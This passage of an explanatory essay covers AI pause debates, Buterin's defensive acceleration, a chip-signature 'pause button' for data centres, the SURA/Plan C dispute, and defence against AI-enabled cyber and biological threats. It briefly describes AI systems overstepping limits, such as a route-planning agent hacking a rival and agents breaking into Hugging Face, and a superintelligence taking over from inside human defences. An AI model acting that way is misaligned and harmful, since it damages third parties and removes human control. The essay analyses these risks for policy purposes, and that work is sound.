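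Bostrom suggests how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Officials might postpone the launch of superintelligence each time the date arrived, much as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep waiting another minute. Those in charge would also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have less reason to hurry than many other people.

A permanent ban could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity might lose most of its potential. It is the only form of delay that should worry people who care mainly about future generations. Suppose a pause lowers the chance of extinction by three percentage points but has a 5% chance of lasting forever. The pause does more harm than good if a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing compared with one that has it, but is slightly better than no pause if that future is worth half as much.

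Cloning is a poor guide to how likely an AI pause is to become permanent. Few companies lose money because they can't clone people, whereas AI companies, their investors and rival governments would press for a pause to end. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. Scientists have also ended pauses before. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. The following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and the work resumed.

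The design of a pause affects how easily it could end. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses up its own lead on safety work, because it ends when a rival catches up. Such leads last only a few months, though, and a company might not want to give one up. A government moratorium could last longer, but might push the work into the military or abroad. A worldwide prohibition would be the hardest to escape and to reverse. A fixed end date, as in the temporary cut in computing power that Buterin has suggested, would make a pause easier to end because its supporters would have to win the argument again to extend it.

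## Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month after it appeared. He agrees with Andreessen about how much technology has done for people, but thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. He calls his proposal d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

### Why direction matters

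Buterin points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. The chart is good evidence about the past, but it includes only disasters that humanity survived.

Vitalik Buterin thinks AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody survives, because it is a new kind of mind that may replace humans as the most capable species on the planet. A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave some survivors, but a hostile superintelligence might not. A friendly superintelligence would also worry him, because people might live in comfort but have no more say in the world than pets do.

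Buterin also thinks that profit-maximising companies will not choose the right technologies by themselves. Suppose a café owner could spend $2,000 on equipment that removes viruses from the air. It would save the owner $500 in sick pay, and save customers and the people they would have infected $10,000. The equipment is worth more than five times its price, but the owner would lose $1,500 by buying it, so someone else has to pay for it or a law has to require it.

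His last premise is that giving a small group control is dangerous, even if the group means well. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler who could watch the population with AI systems and police it with robots would need far fewer people to cooperate.

In November 2023 Buterin asked people on three social platforms whether, if a technology was too dangerous to let everyone use, they would prefer a monopoly over it or a ten-year delay. He tried three possible monopolists, and an overwhelming majority chose delay each time. Many of his followers come from cryptocurrency, where distrust of central authority is common, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

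### Missiles, germs, hackers and lies

Buterin divides defence into four kinds: against large physical attacks, against disease, against hacking and against deception.

Satellite internet is an example of physical defence. A Starlink dish communicates directly with a satellite, so people in a town can still get online if an army destroys its cables and phone masts. The service helped Ukraine stay connected after Russia invaded in 2022. Buterin thinks this kind of resilience is more neglected than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. But Starlink only partly fits his proposal, because Ukrainian forces have also used it to direct drone attacks and one company can switch it off.

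He wants buildings to have cleaner air to reduce the spread of disease. Lamps that emit far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, inactivate airborne viruses. This light barely gets through the dead outer layer of human skin, so the lamps can stay on while people are present. Unlike a vaccine, they also work against viruses that nobody has identified yet.

Such defences can stop an outbreak even if each one is imperfect. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, an outbreak grows. Suppose clean air prevents 40% of those infections and rapid testing prevents 40% of the rest. Each person then infects 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.9 others, so the outbreak dies out.

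For computer security, Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user could prove to a website that she holds a valid passport and is over 18 without giving her name or passport number. The site would then hold no identity documents for hackers to steal. However, the proof can't stop someone from letting a bot use their passport.

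Deception is harder to defend against because people disagree about what is false. Buterin would rather help people judge claims for themselves than give an authority the power to delete them. He admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the software looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

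rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only one side likes a note, the last term explains the ratings, and the note's helpfulness score stays near zero. If both sides like it, the last term cannot explain the ratings, so the score rises, and X shows the note to everyone once the score passes a threshold. But this process is slow, so a false post may reach millions of people before enough volunteers have rated the note.

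### The order in which technologies arrive

Buterin's proposal builds on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom argued that people probably cannot hold back a profitable technology for ever, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted researchers to speed up work on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

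Suppose terrorists will be able to make a new virus in four years, but a defence against it will take eight. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year in between, the total risk is about 8%. Speeding up the defence so that it is ready in four years removes this risk. Doubling the speed of everything halves the risk to about 4%, because the virus becomes possible in two years and the defence arrives in four, leaving a gap of two years instead of four.

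Accelerationists can fairly use this result, but it does not apply to dangers that come from a single step. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only further safety research can lower that chance. If AI development and safety research both go twice as fast, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by the launch, and the risk will still be 10%. The risk falls only if safety research speeds up relative to AI development.

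Buterin adds a second test: whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. He wrote in *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) that he wants defence more like democratic Switzerland than like medieval lords in their castles. A castle is an excellent defence, but it protects the lord from his own peasants as well as from invaders. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Spreads power | Concentrates power |
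|---|---|---|
| **Protects people** | Air filters, vaccines that anyone may make | A castle, or a state that watches everyone to catch terrorists |
| **Helps attackers** | Instructions for making a virus at home | An army of robots that obeys one ruler |

Bostrom's principle alone does not rule out a surveillance state. In a 2019 paper, he considered whether humanity might need constant monitoring of everyone if it became easy for individuals to make weapons of mass destruction. Buterin would first look for another defence.

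The two tests can conflict. A central list of everyone who orders synthetic DNA would help to catch someone assembling a virus, but whoever kept the list could see what every laboratory was working on. Cryptography can ease this conflict by letting a screening service compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences without learning what is in the order. Other conflicts have no comparable technical fix. In deciding whether a government should hold a large stock of defensive weapons, for example, people have to weigh the added protection against the concentration of power.

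Even a world with excellent filters and secure computers might not be safe from a superintelligence. In the 2023 essay, Buterin hoped that people would eventually merge with AI, first through tools that respond closely to their users and later through devices that connect brains to computers. This would keep people involved in decisions as machines improve. But brain surgery and clinical trials are slow, so superintelligence may well arrive before the devices are ready.

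### Liability

By January 2025 Buterin thought that might happen soon. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution* reported that he believed superintelligence could be only five years away. He conceded that his first essay had offered only "vague appeals" to avoid building risky forms of it, and in his second he proposed two policies.

Buterin would start with legal liability for the people who use AI, the companies that deploy it in products and the companies that develop it. Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its routes, and the agent breaks into a rival's computers. If the delivery company has to pay for the damage, it will want a safer agent next time, and developers who can't supply one will lose business. Buterin admits that some users are too poor to pay but says, in a passage that Bitcoinist quotes, that a developer's average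 customer is not.

He also suggested holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owners of laboratories and data centres would then have a reason to secure them, whatever the AI's developer did. But this liability could be harsh on the victims of a clever attack. For example, a small laboratory might go bankrupt because it failed to stop an intruder that most governments could not have stopped either.

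Liability suits Buterin's politics because no official has to decide in advance which AI systems are safe. He accepts that liability works poorly for open-source models, whose developers may be volunteers, and for powerful armies, which courts can rarely punish. It also cannot compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, but it could still reduce the risk of one if companies that pay for small accidents learn to prevent large ones.

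### A pause button for data centres

In case liability seemed too weak, Buterin proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, as ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) and other news sites reported. He thinks a year of urgent preparation could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Governments would set up the system beforehand and use it only if AI's behaviour began to threaten a catastrophe.

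A basic version would require owners to register industrial AI hardware and let inspectors verify its location. U.Today's *AI Pause Button* (2025) also describes Buterin's more advanced version, in which each machine contains a special chip. The chip would let the machine run only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, every machine would stop within a week.

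The same signatures would work for all the machines in the world, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres while keeping another's running. This answers the objection that Buterin, who opposes concentrated power, has proposed a switch that controls the world's computers. The three bodies could still do great damage with the switch, but they could not use it to favour an ally or punish a rival. Laptops and phones would not have the chip, which is one reason Buterin aimed for 90–99% instead of 100%.

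Requiring three signatures makes it easy to stop the machines, perhaps too easy. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, through a strike or a broken computer, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 79%. To reduce that chance to about 1.5%, each body's weekly chance of failing would have to be 0.01%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make accidental shutdowns rarer, but then one body could no longer stop the machines alone.

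If computing power doubles every year, a 90% cut sets it back a little over three years, and a 99% cut sets it back between six and seven. Researchers would keep what they had learned, so AI would be set back less than the hardware. Unless the bodies brought the machines back in stages, all the computing power would return at once when the pause ended, so Patel's worry about companies suddenly training much larger models applies here too.

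Coinlive reported a blunter objection from a user who called the proposal naive because only armies could enforce it, and they would not. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. He is right, but some are much harder than others. Putting a chip in new machines would not restrict the machines companies already own, and a country could secretly make machines without the chip. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments might be able to control new production if the countries that host those factories agreed.

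Anyone who accepts Amodei's case for slowing down by a year or two should not find Buterin's pause too long. But cutting off most computing power would also disrupt scientific research and businesses that rely on AI, which makes it more harmful than a rule that only stops companies from training stronger models.

### Projects under the d/acc name

Some of the money for d/acc has gone to new companies. The investment firm Entrepreneur First runs a programme called "def/acc at EF", which helps people start companies that make defensive technology. The host told listeners about the programme when 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed Buterin about his first essay.

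Supporters also held a one-day summit in November 2024 at Devcon, the conference for Ethereum developers. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists themes ranging from defence against disease to longer lives and decentralised AI. Buterin spoke on the panel with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. This breadth of themes helps attract supporters but makes the label less useful for deciding what to fund, since a treatment for ageing may be well worth developing without protecting anyone from an attack.

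Looking back on d/acc's first year, Buterin cited progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air quality, the success of Community Notes, and governments' use of zero-knowledge proofs in identity documents. Most of this work began independently of d/acc. Twitter launched the forerunner of Community Notes in 2021, nearly three years before the first essay. Balvi, a fund Buterin set up to fight Covid and future pandemics, was also paying for research on airborne disease before d/acc had a name. Existing projects have come together under the name, but defences that would not exist without it are harder to find.

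The second essay also discusses how to pay for defences that, like the café's air filter, mostly benefit people other than the buyer. One method, deep funding, uses AI to divide money among many projects. Competing AI systems estimate how much each piece of work contributed to others, for example how much of the credit for a vaccine belongs to the software its makers used. Human jurors check a random sample of these estimates, and the systems that agree best with the jurors determine the payments. This saves the jurors a lot of time, but the money will still go to the wrong projects if they misjudge what is useful.

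### Plan C

In the autumn of 2026, Buterin's distrust of concentrated power led him to disagree with Scott Alexander, whom he counts among his five greatest heroes, about what AI companies should do if governments never agree on a pause.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, divides the options into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades while researchers worked on alignment or on making people more intelligent. Plan C applies if nobody achieves such a pause in time. Companies that take alignment seriously would keep their lead over those that don't. Shortly before reaching superintelligence, the careful companies would all stop, use their lead to do alignment research, and release a hopefully aligned superintelligence at the last moment before the careless companies overtook them.

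Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of the nearest careless one but only one month ahead of another careful one. Without cooperation, the leader can pause for only a month before losing its lead. If the two careful companies agree to stop at the same level, the leader can pause for up to six months before the careless company catches up.

Alexander wants to save the lead for the end because the best systems to study are the ones closest to superintelligence. Bostrom recommends a late pause for much the same reason. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right. He claims only that it is hard to think of a better plan once a global pause has failed, and he still wants people to work as hard as they can for Plan A.

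### Stopping alone

Alexander was arguing against the view that companies that take alignment seriously should stop building advanced AI even if their rivals continue. He named this position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters also think that employees should resign, including those who work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. Coxon's resignation in September had shown how much attention one departure could attract. Alexander fears that if the most careful people and companies stop, the careless ones will be ahead when superintelligence arrives.

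The two sides have to estimate how much resignations would raise the chance of a global pause and how much they would lower Plan C's chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause has a 10% chance of happening. Humanity would have a 90% chance of survival with a pause and a 50% chance under Plan C without one, so its overall chance is 54%. If resignations double the chance of a pause to 20%, they help as long as Plan C's chance of success stays above 45%. If they raise the chance of a pause by only one percentage point, they do harm if Plan C's chance falls by more than about half a point. Alexander thinks the gain from stopping alone is tiny or negative.

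Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that humanity needs a fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects, though he is not sure, that reasonable versions of SURA would also improve the chances of Plan C. He thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm plainly get results, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

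The attention that followed Coxon's resignation supports Mowshowitz's point about raising awareness. It is weaker evidence that resignations make a treaty more likely, because a treaty needs more than concerned politicians. The effect also depends on who resigns. Losing a researcher who makes its models more capable may slow a company down a little, but losing its best safety researcher may leave it going just as fast with less care.

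In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) defends Alexander on economic grounds. He argues that monitoring and delays cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it is ahead of its rivals. If the leaders paused now, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which would make this a poor time to use up a lead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

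Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise between stopping for good and racing until the last moment, in which one leading company stops work on more capable models and resumes if nobody follows. Its staff would move to alignment and products during the pause, so it could keep earning money. A company with a six-month lead could pause for two months and still be four months ahead. Irving adds that a promise to pause only if others do may be harder to obtain than an outright pause, because companies would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped.

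### A laboratory that everyone must trust

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C even if the companies carry it out as Alexander intends, though he claims only medium confidence in his argument. He thinks the plan amounts to the same thing as the cruder nationalism of some American technology entrepreneurs, because supporters of both believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good people, so they should build it before the bad people do.

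He bases his case on a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well whether their users are right or wrong, from asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which favour people who are right. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, because extra computing power and better models help whoever has them. If ten laboratories each believe they are the most responsible, at least nine are mistaken, but all ten have the same reason to race.

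Buterin thinks the AI community around San Francisco has moved from seeking arrangements that most of humanity could accept ("large-coalition" thinking) to trying to put the right few people in charge ("small-coalition" thinking). People elsewhere have little reason to trust a plan that leaves their future to one or two American companies. This explains why he sympathises with Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models.

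In his reply in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander writes that he, too, prefers a bargain that benefits everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. But if the bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. Similarly, he hates war but would not ask good people to desert Ukraine's army. He would also like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one to do so alone.

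Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the harm that the better side does. He imagines a drug cartel arming itself to overthrow Mexico's government, while a citizen militia plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartel and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartel would have good reason to arrest the militia too. Pace's comparison fits better if the careful company's own system could kill everyone. Ukraine's army does not risk destroying the world by defending the country, and a nuclear deterrent can work without anyone firing it, but Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence.

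Alexander has a partial answer to the charge that his plan would be disastrous if everyone followed it. If every company prioritised a mutual pause, they would all pause and there would be no race. But each company decides for itself when bargaining has failed, and the company in the lead benefits from deciding early. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might not stop when the time came. A binding promise to stop, which outsiders could check, would make Plan C safer and answer part of Buterin's objection.

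Even if the plan worked, it would not meet the whole objection, because a company that nobody elected would control the most powerful technology in history, at least for a time, and would have chosen the values that guided it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists what Buterin wants instead: open access to models, defences spread among many people, cryptographic checks and international oversight. These measures would make humanity less dependent on one company's judgement, but some of them would also give attackers access to powerful AI, so they make sense only if the defences are ready in time.

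## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

Defensive acceleration works only if people can identify protective technologies, develop them faster, and get them into use before attackers do serious harm. How hard this is depends on the field. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw overnight, but installing air-cleaning equipment in a country's buildings would take years.

### What an attack costs

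The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending. Military scholars often express it as a ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object to treating this ratio as fixed. A fixed three-to-one ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, but doubling both sides' spending can change who wins. Invaders can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might well have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

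They argue that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first because they can exploit whatever the defenders have not covered. Once the defenders have covered nearly everything, more spending by both sides favours defence. The same pattern can appear in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each has a 10% chance of finding any particular flaw, the attacker will on average find 9 that the defender has missed (100 × 0.1 × 0.9).

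| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker finds at least one of these |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

In this example, AI that raises both sides' chances of finding each flaw from 10% to 50% makes the program less safe, while AI that raises them from 90% to 99.9% makes it much safer. The defender may also have an advantage the table leaves out, because a company can search its own code before anyone else sees it. If the company finds 99.9% of the flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls to about 5%.

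Higher spending does not always end up favouring the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may do so against drone swarms but probably not against missiles.

### Inventions that no defence could match

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom raises a worse possibility. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

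*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum summary of the paper, quotes his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use any weapon they could get.

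One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes", an imaginary world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home. If one person in 10 million would use such a bomb, today's population would include about 820 attackers. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about eight. He also considers arms races in which whoever strikes first wins, and profitable activities that do ruinous damage to everyone else.

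He regards the hypothesis as an open question. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) applies it to artificial superintelligence (ASI). He notes that nobody yet knows of a cheap and easy way to end humanity, but fears that superintelligence could quickly find one that might have taken people centuries to discover. Even an obedient system could help someone who wanted to cause a disaster. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, but its attacks fell far short of what its leaders wanted. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have usually lacked.

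Societies normally let people innovate and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen thinks this will keep working in the short term, but that institutions may be unable to respond to a sudden change. Experts can also fail to predict one. Admiral William Leahy, one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, told him the atomic bomb would never go off.

Buterin argues that one field can favour attackers without disaster if others favour defenders. He points out that cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that war as a whole became easier for the attacker. This is a good argument about conquest, because a conqueror has to cross a border, defeat an army and then govern the population. It doesn't work for a weapon that can kill most people by itself, such as a biological virus, because strong defences in another field, like computer security, would not stop it.

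Scientists can sometimes choose not to create a dangerous invention. Nielsen describes how researchers working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that the bacteria could cause mass extinctions. But it is enough for a few laboratories to hold back only while nobody else has the skill to do the work, and AI may spread that skill.

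### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI already helps both attackers and defenders in computer security. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but similar systems can repair software. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task.

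A software patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals. Suppose a company takes two weeks to write a patch and its customers take ten weeks to install it. If AI wrote the patch instantly, the computers would still be exposed for ten weeks instead of twelve, and attackers using AI to find flaws faster would have more of them to exploit in that time.

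Programmers can avoid much of this race by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Australian researchers completed such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would need about 23,000 person-years, which is why hardly anyone writes such proofs. AI that can solve open mathematical problems should greatly reduce the work they take.

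This is the kind of technology Buterin is looking for, since an attacker gains little from a proof that a flaw does not exist. But the proof covers only what the specification describes, so it will not protect a company from a faulty chip or an employee who gives away a password. Old programs will also remain in use for years. Security may therefore get worse for some time before it gets better, as in the middle rows of the table.

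### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (the American codebreaking agency) and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies judged that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", but called for a rapid upgrade.

The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of today's encryption. The agency described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat". Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to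 post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Some people took this to mean that AI had broken the internet's encryption. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence of that, though they still advised businesses to move quickly. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several methods that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not call those methods broken or weakened, and that it accepts larger versions of established methods as a stopgap.

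OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) gave more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

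These discoveries are separate from four papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematical structures that two of the new standards rely on. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack those standards, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, which is far beyond any practical computer. Even so, Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

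This was a good result for defenders, who found the weaknesses first, as far as is publicly known, and already had a replacement. But they had it because the American standards agency, concerned about quantum computers, began looking for one in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If the agency had started in December 2026 and taken as long, it would have finished in 2034.

Putting the replacement into use takes longer than publishing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved up their migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. The June order in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives government agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to move their high-value systems, and Matishak and Martin report a final deadline of 2035 for the rest. The NSA warns that some devices are so hard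 to update that their owners may have to replace them.

Switching to new encryption early matters even if nobody can break the old encryption yet, because spies are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital sends a medical record in 2026 that should stay private for 20 years, and someone breaks the old encryption in 2032. A spy who copied the record in 2026 can read it for the last 14 of those years, even if the hospital switched to the new methods in 2027.

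### Detection, clean air and vaccines

Biological defence is harder because an outbreak grows exponentially while people are still preparing a response. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, whereas defenders have to pay for protection every year across whole countries.

Early detection saves the most time. Buterin thinks that testing sewage and looking for unusual numbers of people reporting illness online might have revealed Covid as much as a month sooner. If cases double every five days, they double six times in a month, so officials who learn of an outbreak a month earlier face one 64 times smaller.

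Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States did not authorise the first Covid vaccines until December, mainly because the trials took most of the year. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. That would be a great improvement, but if cases doubled every five days, 100 cases would still become about 100 million in that time.

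Cleaner air and rapid testing can slow the outbreak until the vaccine is ready. If they lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, 100 cases would grow to only 3,200 in 100 days. AI could help design vaccines and tests, but it can do much less to speed up the trials or to fit equipment in buildings.

Air-cleaning equipment has to be installed before an outbreak, and it is expensive. The United States has roughly 100 billion square feet of commercial floor space, so equipping all of it at an assumed $1 a square foot would cost about $100 billion. The equipment would also reduce colds and flu every winter, so it would be useful even if no attack came.

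Incomplete protection is more useful against disease than in computer security, where a single missed flaw may let an attacker in. If each case infects 2.5 others, as in the earlier example, preventing just over 60% of infections ends the outbreak. For a disease as contagious as measles, in which a case can infect 18 others, about 94% of infections must be prevented. So defences that could stop another Covid might not stop a more contagious disease.

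At present, an attacker could probably act faster and more cheaply than defenders could respond. But the main defences already exist, and they mainly need to be funded and installed.

### Tools that serve both sides

Critics of defensive acceleration object that many technologies are as useful for attack as for defence. Nielsen thinks this is true of any deep understanding of nature. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. He doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons.

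Buterin accepts part of the objection. He admires how Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with drones, but the same drones could attack a peaceful country's ports. He is wary of speeding up military technology because nobody can know who will be using it in five years, or against whom. His preferred examples, such as air filters, are almost useless to an attacker.

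A program that finds software flaws is a harder case, because its effect depends on who gets it first. If defenders have it six months before anyone else, they can repair much of what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start with their cryptographic discoveries, by telling the government and restricting access while people upgrade. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A head start requires keeping some knowledge secret for a time, which conflicts with Buterin's wish to spread power and information widely.

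### Who pays for defence

Markets tend to underfund defences because most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for them, such as the customers of a café with clean air. Buterin proposes public funding and new ways of distributing it. He says many useful biological defences would need no authoritarian powers and would take at most $5 billion from governments, but that public interest collapsed in February 2022, when the war in Ukraine replaced Covid in the news.

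Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP, or roughly $850 billion, in lost activity during the pandemic. A $5 billion programme would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by 0.6 percentage points, even without counting the lives saved.

Governments can also act as customers. The NSA tells operators of national security systems to require the new cryptography in their contracts, so suppliers have to build it in to win the business. A government that bought only proven software, or rented only offices with clean air, could create a market for those too. A purchasing rule depends less on voters' attention than a grant programme does, because it stays in force until someone repeals it.

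### Defences against a superintelligence

A defence that works against people may fail against a superintelligence. The cryptographic discoveries are a small example, since human experts had apparently missed weaknesses that had always been there. A superintelligence might find a way into a system that people had attacked for decades without success.

Some defences work however intelligent the attacker is. An air filter removes a virus no matter who designed it, and no attacker can make a correct mathematical proof false. But an intelligent attacker can look for whatever the defence does not cover, such as a false assumption behind the proof or a person it can deceive. A superintelligence could also wait for people to give it control of power stations and armies, which would put it inside the defences.

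Buterin proposes spreading defensive AI tools so widely that no single organisation has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* also describes his proposed "transparent sandbox", which would store parts of a model's weights in different countries so that no organisation held all of them. These measures would make it harder for one company to seize power. They would help less if the defensive tools were themselves misaligned, or if one system became far more capable than all the others.

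Buterin also hopes that humans will eventually merge with AI, but Nielsen argues that making people more intelligent would increase the danger from new weapons, because more people would be able to invent them. Defensive technology can make a takeover slower and harder, and give people more time to notice it, but it can't replace alignment. Buterin's proposal for an emergency cut in computing power suggests that he doesn't expect it to.

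### Models that anyone can download

People who support open-weight models and people who fear them both argue from defence. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers to search its software for flaws without sending private data to a foreign company, and no company or government can cut off its access. This is one reason Buterin sympathises with the laboratories that release such models.

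But a developer cannot withdraw a model after discovering that it helps people make weapons, and Nielsen reports that users can remove the safeguards cheaply. For software, wide access may still favour defenders in the end. For biology it is more dangerous, because a model helps attackers at once, while defenders still need years to install protections even with its help.

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders have until an open model catches up to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in May 2026 that open models were at most a few months behind the best models.

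Defenders may get longer than this if a company finds the danger before releasing its model, as happened with cryptography. For example, if the best public models are three months ahead of open models and four months behind the company's unreleased model, defenders get seven months' warning. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that discoveries like these could be much more frightening if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. But the lead does little to help defenders if the company keeps the danger to itself or someone steals the model.

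| Defence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Writing and installing an urgent software repair | Weeks to months |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own move to new cryptography | Up to 7 months from the announcement |
| A vaccine, at the speed of the first Covid ones | About 11 months to authorisation |
| The American government's high-value systems | 4 to 5 years |
| Clean air in most buildings | Probably a decade or more |

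Seven months is enough to make most software repairs and perhaps, if CEPI reaches its target, to design and trial a vaccine, but not to vaccinate the world. Restricting open models could add some months, which would help defenders who can use the extra time, such as a power company repairing its control systems. It would make little difference to work that takes five or ten years. Governments would have to start that work before any model, open or closed, shows that they need it.
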